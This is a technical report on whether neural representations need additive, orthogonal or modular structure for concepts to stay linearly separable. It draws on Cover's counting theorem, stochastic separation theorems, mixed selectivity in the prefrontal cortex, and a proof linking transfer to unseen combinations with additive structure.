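# Do Neural Representations Need Compositional, Modular Structure to Keep Concepts Separable?

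## What counts as separable and what counts as modular

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. In an artificial network, each unit is a calculation that multiplies the outputs of earlier units by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a brain, the units are neurons and their outputs are firing rates. Each unit produces one number in response to an input such as a photograph, so a layer of 500 units turns the photograph into a list of 500 numbers.

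Such a list is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Neuroscientists usually call this the neural state space and machine-learning researchers the representation space; this report uses "representation space" for both. A concept is a property of inputs that can take two or more values, such as colour or shape. A combination is a choice of one value for every concept, such as "red circle". With k two-valued concepts there are 2^k combinations, which is more than a million when k is 20.

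Researchers test whether the space holds a concept in usable form by fitting a linear readout, or linear probe. It multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In symbols, a point z counts as red if w·z + b > 0, where w is the list of weights and the number b sets the threshold. The resulting boundary is flat (a line for two units, a plane for three, a hyperplane for more). Researchers limit the readout to a flat boundary because, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, a powerful enough readout could memorise which point belongs to which input, and then any network that kept its inputs distinct would pass.

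Concepts are separable, roughly, when simple readouts can recover them. Researchers disagree about what a network needs for that. Some think its representations must be compositional, so that the representation of "red circle" is a red part plus a circle part, or modular, so that one part of the network handles colour and another handles shape. Others think the network only needs enough dimensions. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. In *GAC update*, a conference abstract on the structure of the neural code, Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) trace seemingly contradictory findings to inconsistently defined terms, to the mixing of single-neuron and whole-population descriptions, and to properties that depend on the choice of axes. All three problems affect the terms "separable" and "modular".

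### Four senses of "separable"

The least demanding form of separability concerns one concept. Red and blue inputs are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts every red input on one side and every blue input on the other. Real data make this harder because a category fills a cloud of points, as Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry*. Photographs of dogs differ in viewing angle, size and breed, and neurons respond a little differently even to the same photograph shown twice. The boundary has to pass between the whole dog cloud and the whole cat cloud. Each cloud is a concept manifold, the set of all points produced by inputs that share one concept value.

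Being able to read out one concept from a representation does not guarantee that another can be read out. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) describe an extreme layout in which all conditions that share a property cluster tightly together. If every red input were represented by one point and every blue input by another, a readout could identify colour perfectly but could not distinguish between shapes of the same colour.

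A stronger claim is joint readability, meaning that every concept has a working readout in the same space. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh define this formally. They call a representation "linearly compositional" if a single table of weights W and list of offsets b turn each point z into scores, Wz + b, whose highest entry for each concept picks out the right value, for every combination of values. Despite the name, this definition requires only readability. They later derive, from further assumptions, that the points must be sums of parts.

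Joint readability also depends on which concepts someone chooses to list. The list includes colour and shape, but usually not "either a red circle or a blue triangle". A stricter standard considers every dichotomy, meaning every way of dividing the points into two labelled groups. Bernardi and colleagues measure this with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of a linear readout over all dichotomies that split the conditions into equal halves. Their task had eight conditions, which allow 35 such splits if we ignore which half gets which label, and only a few of these correspond to anything an experimenter would name.

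Unlike the definitions above, the definition of transfer refers to training data. A readout transfers if it works on combinations that were absent from its training set. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, illustrate this with red and blue circles and triangles, where a shape readout is fitted on only the red items and then tested on the blue ones. Ordinary testing doesn't measure transfer, because the training set includes examples of all four combinations. Bernardi and colleagues average performance over the possible choices of training and test conditions. Uselis and colleagues are stricter and require success from every training set in a specified class, so a representation could do well on average and still fail their requirement.

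The last sense concerns intervention, meaning that one can change or remove a concept without disturbing another. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) treats removal as a projection. It splits a language model's representation space into a concept subspace, which is supposed to hold all the information about one concept, and the subspace orthogonal to it. Projecting a point onto the orthogonal subspace should delete the concept. One can change a concept by adding a vector v to a point, which shifts the score of a linear readout with weights w by w·v. A vector that turns English into French therefore leaves the readout for grammatical gender unchanged exactly when w·v is zero for that readout.

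In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build a theory around this kind of independence in language models. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language (English or French) and gender (male or female) qualify, since the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because the two changes cannot vary independently. Causal separability is a property of the concepts and the possible outputs, so it does not depend on what the network does with them. A theorem links it to the network by showing that, if a concept has a suitable vector in the space that represents the context, adding that vector raises the probability of the target value and leaves the probabilities for causally separable concepts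 unchanged.

Park and colleagues also want causally separable concepts to be orthogonal, but training does not fix the angles between them. Applying an invertible linear map to the word vectors and a compensating map to the context vectors can change the angles without changing any predicted probability. Park and colleagues therefore define a new measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and estimate it from the model's vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same measure and treats near-zero products between concepts as a sign of approximate separability. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The objection has some force because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions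 are nearly orthogonal anyway, so a near-zero product is weak evidence by itself.

### Additive, orthogonal, modular

"Structure" needs the same unpacking. A representation is additive if each combination's point is the sum of one vector per concept value:

z(red, circle) = u(red) + u(circle).

Compositional structure is easy to test for with two colours and two shapes. The step from triangle to circle must be the same for red items as for blue ones, so the four points form a parallelogram. This structure is attractive because it can represent many combinations with few parts. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a researcher on Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, gives an example with three colours and three shapes. Six parts are enough to build every coloured shape, while a system that memorises the combinations needs nine entries. In general,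 k concepts with n values each need n·k vectors to cover n^k combinations.

Cross-concept orthogonality also requires the step that changes colour to be perpendicular to the step that changes shape. Two values of the same concept, such as red and blue, can be at any angle to each other. The angle between the colour and shape directions determines how much shape differences shrink when an engineer deletes colour by flattening the space along the colour direction. At 90 degrees, shape differences keep their full length. At 45 degrees they shrink to 71 percent of it, and at 10 degrees to 17 percent, where a little noise could obscure them.

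Modularity is about which part of the network carries what. Unit-level modularity means that disjoint sets of units carry distinct functions. Subspace modularity asks only for distinct sets of directions, and a direction may run across all the units at once. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, draw the line between geometry, which stays the same when the whole set of points rotates, and modularity, which concerns groups of neurons. (Their modularity is a little looser than the unit-level kind, since neurons that share a pattern of responses can form a group even if the pattern mixes several variables.)

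How modular a network appears depends heavily on how freely the analyst can redraw the axes. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares permutations, which only sort the existing units into groups, with rotations and with general invertible maps, which can also stretch and shear the space. It finds clearer modules as the freedom grows. But some stretch or shear can make any two distinct directions perpendicular, so separating two concepts with an invertible map is an easier test than finding them in different units. The causal inner product uses the same kind of transformation, so its value depends on a single inner product working for many concepts at once.

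A network can also be modular in its weights, with strong connections inside groups of units and few between them. Weights and activity can each be modular without the other. For example, a layer in which every unit mixes colour and shape can feed a layer with one pure colour unit and one pure shape unit. The later layer's activity is modular, yet each of its units may receive input from every unit in the earlier layer.

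If one set of units responds only to colour, another responds only to shape, and nothing else varies, then the representation is additive, orthogonal across concepts and modular in subspaces. But a network can have all three properties without any unit that is specific to colour or to shape.

In that case, its units show mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to several concepts at once. The mixing is linear if a unit's response to a combination is the sum of a colour contribution and a shape contribution, and nonlinear otherwise. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the familiar nonlinear example of a "grandmother cell", which responds to one conjunction of features but to none of the features alone. With two colours and two shapes, one can test for linearity by adding the unit's responses to the red circle and the blue triangle, then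 subtracting its responses to the red triangle and the blue circle. The mixing is linear if the result is zero. Because vectors add unit by unit, a representation is additive exactly when every unit passes this test.

### Two colours and two shapes in three layouts

The four items that Fascianelli and colleagues use are enough to pull these properties apart. Three layouts, with each item as a single noiseless point and with activity counted relative to a baseline so that it can be negative, look like this:

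| Combination | Upright square | Square rotated by 45° | One-hot points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (0, √2) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red triangle | (1, −1) | (√2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | (−√2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue triangle | (−1, −1) | (0, −√2) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the upright square, unit 1 encodes colour and unit 2 encodes shape. Each of the four points can carry either of two labels, so there are 16 dichotomies. Two of them give all four points the same label, which a linear readout can do with an extreme threshold. Eight separate one point from the other three, which a line can always do. Four more split the points by colour or by shape, with the labels either way round. A linear readout can therefore produce 14 of the 16 dichotomies.

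The remaining two dichotomies are exclusive-or, which groups the red circle with the blue triangle against the other pair, and its complement, which swaps the labels. No line can produce either split. The red circle and the blue triangle sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the weights cancel when their scores are added, leaving 2b. If both scores are above zero, b must be positive. The other two points also lie opposite each other, so if both of their scores are below zero, b must be negative. Exclusive-or would require b to be both, which is impossible. A line can therefore separate 14 of the square's 16 dichotomies, and joint readability of colour and shape is perfect.

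Unit-level modularity is perfect too. Silencing unit 1 removes colour but leaves shape intact, and silencing unit 2 does the reverse. Lesion researchers call this pattern a double dissociation.

If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, any boundary rotates with the points, so the same 14 dichotomies are separable and the same two are not. The sum of the two activities now gives colour (√2 for both red items, −√2 for both blue ones), and unit 2 minus unit 1 gives shape. The representation is still additive, and the colour step is still perpendicular to the shape step. Bernardi and colleagues observe that rotation also leaves transfer unchanged for a linear readout.

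Silencing a unit, however, now damages the readout of both concepts. Without unit 1, only the activity of unit 2 is left, which is √2 for the red circle, 0 for the red triangle and the blue circle, and −√2 for the blue triangle. No readout can tell apart the two items at zero, which differ in both colour and shape. Even a refitted linear readout classifies at most three of the four items correctly, whether for colour or for shape. Silencing unit 2 instead merges the red circle with the blue triangle and does the same damage. Some error is unavoidable with one number left, because each concept's linear readout sets one threshold, and two thresholds divide a line into only three intervals, too few for four combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that, in general, k concepts need at least k dimensions.

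An experimenter who silenced these units one at a time would find neither a colour module nor a shape module, but one who removed directions would find both. Projecting out the direction along which the two activities rise together deletes colour and spares shape, while projecting out the direction along which one rises as the other falls deletes shape and spares colour. The double dissociation is now between subspaces rather than units. The rotation kept both concepts readable and removed only their alignment with the units.

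The one-hot layout gives each combination its own unit. The four points are all √2 apart, so they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which is three-dimensional even though each point has four coordinates. Every dichotomy is separable, including exclusive-or. We can produce any of the 16 labellings by setting each unit's weight to the label its item should get, +1 or −1, and the threshold to zero, so that each item's score equals its label.

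The drawback is that the mixing is nonlinear. The unit for "red circle" responds 1, 0, 0, 0, so the arithmetic check yields 1. If we measure the points from their common average and rotate the axes suitably, every item has three coordinates, each either ½ or −½. The first is colour and the second is shape. The third is exclusive-or, which is positive for the red circle and the blue triangle and negative for the other two, and it makes the extra two dichotomies separable. The tetrahedron is therefore a half-size square with one pair of opposite corners raised and the other pair lowered along the exclusive-or axis. Two thirds of the variance around the average is additive. The last third cannot be produced by adding a colour vector and a shape vector, which is one reason a shape readout fitted only to the red points gives no information about the shapes of the blue ones.

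Bernardi and colleagues describe one intermediate layout, a distorted square in which every dichotomy is separable and readouts still transfer well. Any lift of the corners makes exclusive-or readable if there is no noise, but otherwise the lift has to be large enough to stand out from the noise.

The tetrahedron also complicates removal. Projecting out the colour axis prevents any linear readout from recovering colour and leaves shape untouched. A nonlinear readout could still recover colour, because an item is red if its shape coordinate and its height have the same sign, and blue if they differ. Deleting either concept completely while keeping the other requires removing the height as well. Colour and shape therefore have separate axes for a linear readout, but their full subspaces overlap. A claim that a concept has been removed needs to specify whether it is only unavailable to a linear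 readout or absent altogether.

There are three main positions on whether separability needs structure. The first holds that high dimension is enough. If points are spread over enough independent directions, as in the tetrahedron, linear readouts can recover colour, shape and nearly any other grouping without additive or modular structure. The second, which Uselis and colleagues defend, holds that a readout can transfer dependably to combinations it has not been trained on only if the representation is additive, with different concepts at right angles. The third holds that modules arise from constraints and pressure for efficiency, not because the readout needs them. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) traces separate neurons for separate factors to non-negative firing and economy of activity, while *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*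 (2024) stresses the range of values that the encoded variables cover.

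## The case that high dimension is enough

Suppose a layer of 500 units represents each combination of concept values by a random list of 500 numbers. The list for a red circle has no part for red or for circle, and no group of units specialises in colour. A linear readout can still recover colour, shape or any other grouping, as long as there are no more than 500 combinations. Fitting the readout means solving one equation per combination: w·z = 1 if the combination should get one label and w·z = −1 if it should get the other, where z is the combination's list and w is the readout's 500 weights. A solution exists whenever the lists are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and random lists almost always are. Eight two-valued concepts form 256 combinations, so linear readouts could recover all eight concepts from this layer, as well as every other way of dividing the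 combinations into two groups.

In this argument, "separable" means that linear readouts can produce every dichotomy of a fixed set of points, which includes joint readability. The argument concerns representations that lack additive structure and unit-level modularity.

### Counting dichotomies

Once there are more points than dimensions, the equations outnumber the weights and some labellings become impossible. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how many points a boundary can handle, using a theorem from classical geometry. Take P points in N dimensions and assume that they are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of dichotomies that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is then

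C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

The positions of the points do not appear in the formula. Any arrangement in general position gives the same count.

A short argument by Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, shows where the formula comes from. Start with P points and add one more. Some of the existing dichotomies have a separating boundary that passes exactly through the new point. Nudging that boundary to one side or the other puts the new point in either class, so each of these dichotomies turns into two. Every other dichotomy forces a label on the new point and remains one. The new total is therefore the old total plus the number of dichotomies that a boundary through the new point can produce. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves the same problem in one dimension fewer.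 Hence

C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, N) = 2. In one dimension the only boundary through the origin is the origin itself, so C(P, 1) = 2 as well. The rest follows by addition, each entry being the sum of the entry above it and the entry above and to the left:

| Points P | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | All labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
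| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |

For a readout with a threshold, N in this table is one more than the number of dimensions the points lie in, because the threshold acts like a weight on an additional unit whose activity is always 1. The square of coloured shapes lies in two dimensions, so N = 3 and the table gives 14 dichotomies, matching a direct count. The tetrahedron lies in three dimensions, so N = 4 and all 16 dichotomies are available.

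For two points in one dimension, four in two and six in three, exactly half of the possible labellings are separable. The same is true whenever P = 2N. The fraction of labellings that are separable, C(P, N)/2^P, equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than N heads. If P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of the two sides comes up fewer than N times. By symmetry, that side is heads with probability one half.

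In high dimensions, the share of labellings that linear readouts can produce falls abruptly around two points per dimension. With 500 dimensions, they can produce more than 99.9 percent of the labellings of 900 points but only about 0.1 percent of the labellings of 1,100. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also considered adding randomly labelled points one at a time until no linear boundary fits them. In N dimensions, the number of points that can be fitted has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get N heads, which averages 2N. He therefore put the capacity of a linear readout at two points per weight.

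By this measure, additive structure is a disadvantage. An additive representation of three two-valued concepts places their eight combinations at the corners of a three-dimensional box. A linear readout could produce 128 of the 256 possible labellings if these eight points were in general position, but it can produce only 104 because the four corners of each face lie in the same plane. If the same eight combinations are spread over seven dimensions, it can produce all 256.

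But general position is a weak condition. If the layer has spare dimensions, almost any random jitter, however slight, will put the corners of a flat square into general position. Cover's theorem counts boundaries regardless of how close they pass to the points, so it doesn't guarantee that the points stay separable once there is noise.

### Picking one point out of millions

Cover's capacity grows in proportion to the dimension, but the number of points can grow exponentially with the dimension if the task is only to separate each point from all the others. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) proves that flat boundaries can very probably do this for every point in a random set of that size. An explicit formula gives each boundary, so no training is necessary.

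The proof relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of random quantities in high dimensions to stay very close to their typical values. Multiplying the radius of a solid ball in N dimensions by r multiplies its volume by r^N. In 100 dimensions, a ball with 95 percent of the original radius has only 0.6 percent of the original volume, so nearly all points drawn uniformly from the ball lie close to its surface. Two random directions are also nearly perpendicular, so the other points extend very little in the direction of any given point.

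Take a point x in a ball of radius 1 and draw a boundary at right angles to its direction, at distance r from the centre. The boundary isolates x if x lies further out than r and no other point lands in the cap that the boundary slices off. A point falls short of r with probability r^N. The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(1 − r²), so another point lands there with probability at most ½(1 − r²)^(N/2). Adding up every way in which the construction could fail for P points gives

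probability that every point is separable ≥ 1 − P·r^N − ½P(P−1)(1 − r²)^(N/2).

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) give the example of 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions. With r = 1/√2, the bound puts the chance of any failure at about 0.3 percent, within the 1 percent they state. Adding four dimensions roughly doubles the permitted number of points. But with the same r in 20 dimensions, the bound guarantees a 99 percent chance of success for only four points.

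This version of the theorem assumes that the points are independent and uniformly distributed in a ball. Gorban and colleagues extend it to points in a cube with independent coordinates, to Gaussian distributions and to a much broader family. The essential condition is that no region of exponentially small volume has a high probability. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) sharpens the estimates for several classes of distribution and relaxes the assumption that the points are independent and identically distributed. These conditions rule out data that have many coordinates but lie on a line, a low-dimensional plane or a gently bending curve.

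Trained networks tend to produce data that are less than ideal. Gorban and colleagues tested the theorem on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people, which a face-recognition network had turned into lists of 128 numbers. They reduced these to 57 dimensions and tested whether each photograph could be separated from the rest with a safety margin. A photograph passed if no other photograph reached more than 90 percent as far along its direction. 751 photographs (5.7 percent) failed, but only 13 failed when compared only with photographs of other people, because the network had placed pictures of the same person close together, as it was trained to do. After rescaling to equal length, the photographs were about as easy to separate as random points on a sphere in 14 to 16 dimensions, depending on the margin, so the number of units can greatly overstate the dimension that determines how easily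 data can be separated.

Separating one point from the rest is also a much weaker result than splitting a set into two large classes. If 20 points lie on a circle in two dimensions, a line can cut off any one of them, but lines can produce only 382 of the 1,048,576 possible two-class labellings. In the 100-dimensional ball, a hyperplane can separate each of the 2.7 million points from the rest. But Cover's capacity for a linear classifier with a threshold in that space is 202 randomly labelled points, so a random division of the 2.7 million into two halves has essentially no chance of being separable.

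The theorem is thus more relevant to a unit that recognises one item than to a readout for colour, which has to put many points on each side. Gorban and colleagues apply it mainly to single items, using it to explain "concept cells" in the human temporal lobe, such as neurons that respond both to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to her printed name.

They also tried to correct a network's mistakes with a single linear rule. The network had found 2,896 of the 4,039 pedestrians in a video and raised 189 false alarms, and the rule used the network's internal activity to filter out the false alarms. It could remove one without losing any correct detections, but as the researchers adjusted it to remove more, it discarded more correct detections too. The difference between separating one point and separating a large class therefore also matters in practice.

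### How nonlinear mixing adds dimensions

Adding units does not necessarily add dimensions. If there are two colours and two shapes, the responses of a thousand neurons that respond only to colour and a thousand that respond only to shape vary along just two directions. This remains true if each neuron adds the two signals, because the sums lie in the same plane. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue on these grounds that highly specialised neurons limit what a linear readout can do. Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity can supply the missing directions.

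One such unit is enough for exclusive-or. Take the upright square, with red and circle as 1 and blue and triangle as −1, and add a unit with activity

h = max(0, colour + shape − 1).

Its activity is 1 for the red circle and 0 for the other three items. The score 4h − colour − shape − 1 is 1 for the red circle and the blue triangle and −1 for the other two, so a linear readout can separate the two pairs, which no line could do in the original plane.

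Random weights work too. The added unit can be max(0, a·colour + b·shape + t), where a, b and t are random numbers. If the unit is active for all four items, its response is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus t, and if it is inactive for all four, it contributes nothing. In every other case its response has an exclusive-or component, provided that neither a nor b is exactly zero. The size of that component varies from unit to unit, and a readout can combine the responses of many random units. With more concepts and enough random units, the points for all the combinations become linearly independent, so a linear readout can produce any labelling of them.

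Cover showed in a 1964 report that the same count applies when the readout works on any fixed list of measurements of the input, including products of coordinates, with N equal to the number of measurements. A boundary that is flat in the space of measurements can be curved in the original space. With two inputs x and y, the six measurements 1, x, y, x², xy and y² raise the capacity to 12 points. A layer of random nonlinear units raises capacity in the same way, using random measurements instead of hand-picked ones.

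Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, can produce this mixing without being designed to. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes random recurrent networks whose units combine a target's location with its place in a sequence, as neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex do. Random feedback mixes present inputs with traces of past ones, which is useful when the right response depends on what came before. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports cells in mice that mix a remembered cue with a visible one during a navigation task whose solution is an exclusive-or.

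The best-known test of the dimension argument in a brain is *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. This region at the front of the brain is associated with planning and working memory. The monkeys saw two objects, one after the other. In one version of the task they then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in the other they picked out the remembered objects in order by looking at them. The task had 24 conditions, one for each combination of two versions, four possible first objects and three possible second objects.

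In this design an additive code can span at most eight dimensions: one for the average activity, one for the task and three for the object at each of the two positions in the sequence. A code with nonlinear mixing can span 24. By Cover's reasoning, the number of dichotomies that linear readouts can produce grows exponentially with the dimension, so Rigotti and colleagues tested how many dichotomies of the conditions were readable and estimated the dimension from that number. Their estimate was close to the maximum of 24.

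They also altered the data so that no individual neuron's average response distinguished the values of a chosen task variable, and found that the population still carried information about the variable. If the averages for two values match in every neuron, any linear readout gives both values the same average score and cannot separate them. A decoder has to use the mixed responses differently, for instance by first identifying the full condition and then looking up the variable. The result therefore shows that information survives the loss of simple selectivity, which is a weaker property than linear separability.

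When the monkeys made mistakes, the estimated dimension collapsed, although the identities of the objects could still be decoded. The monkeys apparently remembered the objects but had lost some of the nonlinear mixing. We would expect this if the brain needed high dimension to turn memory into the right response. But this is a correlation, and inattention, for example, could cause both the mistakes and the collapse. The readouts were also fitted and tested on the same set of conditions, so the result concerns dichotomies of those conditions and doesn't show whether the readouts would transfer to new ones.

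High dimension can also protect against noise, which Cover's count leaves out. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes in which each neuron responds to one combination of m concept values. If m = 1, a neuron might respond to red whatever the shape. If m equals k, the number of concepts, each neuron responds to one complete combination. With n values per concept, such a code has (k choose m)·n^m neurons. The squared distance between the two closest complete combinations, divided by the total squared firing rate, is 2m/k, so increasing m moves them further apart for the same activity.

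For six concepts with ten values each, the comparison looks like this:

| Concept values per neuron | Neurons | Squared distance per unit of activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

Full mixing moves the closest combinations about 2.4 times further apart at equal activity. Johnston and colleagues found that, in many cases, mixed codes make errors orders of magnitude less often than unmixed codes that use the same number of spikes. But full mixing needs a million neurons instead of 60, and its errors can be larger. In the unmixed code, the nearest wrong answer differs in one concept, so the readout might report a red square as a blue square. In the fully mixed code, every wrong combination is equally near, so a single error can change all six concepts.

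### What a good fit says about new points

All of these results concern readouts for points already in the set. A readout may still classify a new photograph of a familiar red circle correctly, since the new point will usually lie near those of earlier photographs and a wide margin will absorb the difference. But in the random layer of 500 units, the point for an unseen combination is independent of all the others. If the random numbers are symmetric around zero and the boundary passes through the origin, a readout fitted to the other points is equally likely to give the new one a positive or a negative score. Its accuracy on new combinations is therefore 50 percent on average, however well it fits the old ones.

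Cover's recursion extends this argument beyond random codes. A separable labelling of P points leaves a new point ambiguous if one separating boundary would put it in the first class and another would put it in the second. This happens exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new point, and the recursion counts these labellings. The fraction of separable labellings that leave the new point ambiguous is C(P, N−1) divided by C(P, N).

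With fewer training points than dimensions, every labelling of those points is separable, and each leaves a new point ambiguous, meaning that it could still take either label. In 500 dimensions, 95 percent of separable labellings still leave the new point ambiguous after 1,000 training points. The figure drops to about a third at 2,000 points and a tenth at 5,500, but at those sizes a random labelling is almost never separable. A successful fit therefore starts to constrain new points only when there are enough training points that most labellings would have failed.

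Ambiguity does not mean the readout will be wrong. Cover notes that his analysis ignores the clustering of points by category and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the classes. Either could favour the correct answer. The *curse of dimensionality* page on 37steps, a pattern-recognition website, objects more broadly that Cover's calculation treats all labellings as equally probable, which never happens in practice. It calls such theories beautiful but almost useless for recognising patterns.

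The complaint is fair if the goal is to predict how well a real classifier performs. Colour is not a random labelling of photographs, and a network trained on photographs will not scatter red objects at random. But this makes the arrangement of the points more important, and Cover's count is the same for every arrangement in general position. The count is 16 for both the tetrahedron and the distorted square, although readouts transfer only in the distorted square.

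## The case that new combinations require additive structure

Anyone who can think that a red circle is above a blue triangle can also think that a blue triangle is above a red circle. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this regularity systematicity, meaning that the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others with related contents. They took it as evidence that thoughts have parts, since a mind that can build one of these thoughts can build the other from the same pieces. If a mind stored each thought as an unstructured whole, it could have one and lack the other, and it would be a coincidence that no one is like this.

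They opposed connectionism, the proposal that networks of simple units explain how the mind works. They accepted that networks can compute almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, though this usually takes a very large number of units when the inputs and outputs have many parameters. But they argued that connectionist representations lack combinatorial structure, so the mind cannot be a connectionist network at the cognitive level, where its states represent things in the world. In their view, a network could at most be the hardware that runs a system of symbols.

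The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that they had overlooked distributed representations, in which each part of a thought is a pattern across many units. Gayler credits Smolensky's 1990 tensor product networks with showing that a network can attach values to variables and represent nested structures. Such a network has a vector for each role (upper object, lower object) and one for each filler (red circle, blue triangle). It multiplies every entry of a role vector by every entry of its filler's vector and adds up the resulting grids of products. If the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, multiplying the total by one of them returns exactly that role's filler, even if every unit contributes to every part.

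A tensor product is an additive representation, with one vector for each choice of filler in each role. If the roles are perpendicular, the vectors for different concepts are also orthogonal. This shows that a network can have constituents, but it doesn't establish that a network needs them, since a layer of random weights can make every concept readable without any. Uselis and colleagues argue that they are necessary, based on transfer to unseen combinations.

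### Three requirements

A readout for "person" should work both on common photographs, such as a cat lying on a person, and on rare ones, such as a person lying on a cat. Uselis and colleagues formalize this expectation. A fixed network, the encoder, maps each combination of concept values to a point. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce errors, trains a linear readout for each concept on some of the combinations. A rule specifies which sets of combinations are valid training sets. The readouts must meet three requirements.

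Divisibility requires the readouts' boundaries to leave a region of the space for every combination. A point in one region would count as red and a circle, a point in another as red and a triangle, and so on. This constrains only the boundaries, so the actual points may still lie in the wrong regions.

Transferability requires the readouts to classify every combination correctly after training on any valid set. It implies divisibility, since a readout can't correctly classify a combination that has no region.

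Stability requires readouts to give the same probabilities whichever valid training set is used. If a readout trained on one valid set gives a 90 percent probability that a photograph shows something red, a readout trained on any other valid set must also give 90 percent.

The theorem applies to k two-valued concepts, linear readouts and gradient descent on the logistic loss, which penalises a readout for assigning low probability to the correct label. It covers two rules for which training sets are valid. The first allows every set containing just over half of the combinations (2^(k−1) + 1 of them). The second allows crosses, which consist of an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. For 20 concepts, a training set has 524,289 combinations under the first rule and 21 under the second. Under either rule, a representation that meets all three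 requirements must be additive and orthogonal across concepts.

### The proof for two colours and two shapes

With two colours and two shapes, both rules allow any set of three of the four items. This case contains all the steps of the proof.

The colour readout has score w·z + b, which is positive for red and negative for blue. If a flat boundary can separate the training points, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns w towards the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points, and the maximum-margin boundary crosses the midpoint of the shortest segment between the two hulls at right angles. If we scale w and b so that the ends of this segment score +1 and −1, the vector from the blue end to the red end is 2w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The support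 vectors are the training points that score exactly +1 or −1.

Now suppose the training set is the blue circle, the red circle and the blue triangle. The red circle is the only red item, so the segment has to end there and the red circle scores exactly +1. Each of the four items is likewise the only example of its colour when the other item of that colour is left out. By stability, the colour readout is the same for all four training sets, so it gives both red items exactly +1 and both blue items exactly −1. For the same reason, a single shape readout gives +1 to both circles and −1 to both triangles.

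The next step is to show that changing the colour always moves the point by the same vector. In the training set above, suppose the segment starts at the red circle and ends a fraction λ of the way from the blue circle to the blue triangle. The shape score at that endpoint is 1 − 2λ, so the score changes by −2λ from the red end to the blue end.

Now suppose the training set is the red circle, the blue circle and the red triangle. The blue circle is the only blue item, so the segment has one end there and the other on the line between the two red items, a fraction γ of the way from the red circle to the red triangle. The shape score is 1 − 2γ at the red end and 1 at the blue end, a change of +2γ. Stability makes the colour readout the same for both training sets, so both segments are the same vector, −2w/‖w‖², and change the shape score by the same amount. Hence −2λ = 2γ. Neither fraction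 can be negative, so both are zero, and the segment runs from the red circle to the blue circle.

The same reasoning gives the same vector from the red triangle to the blue triangle. The four points therefore form a parallelogram, which is additive structure. With more concepts, the same calculation shows that changing one concept doesn't move the point along any of the others, and every combination's point is a starting point plus one fixed step for each concept that differs.

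The colour step is parallel to w. Changing the shape leaves the colour score at +1 or −1, so the shape step has no component along w and is perpendicular to the colour step.

Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for crosses. Essentially the same argument works for the larger training sets, because one of them contains a single red item and every blue item, so the red item is again a support vector.

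### The converse and the number of examples

Conversely, if a representation of two-valued concepts is additive and orthogonal across concepts, gradient descent on any valid training set produces the same readouts as training on the full set, and these readouts transfer to new combinations.

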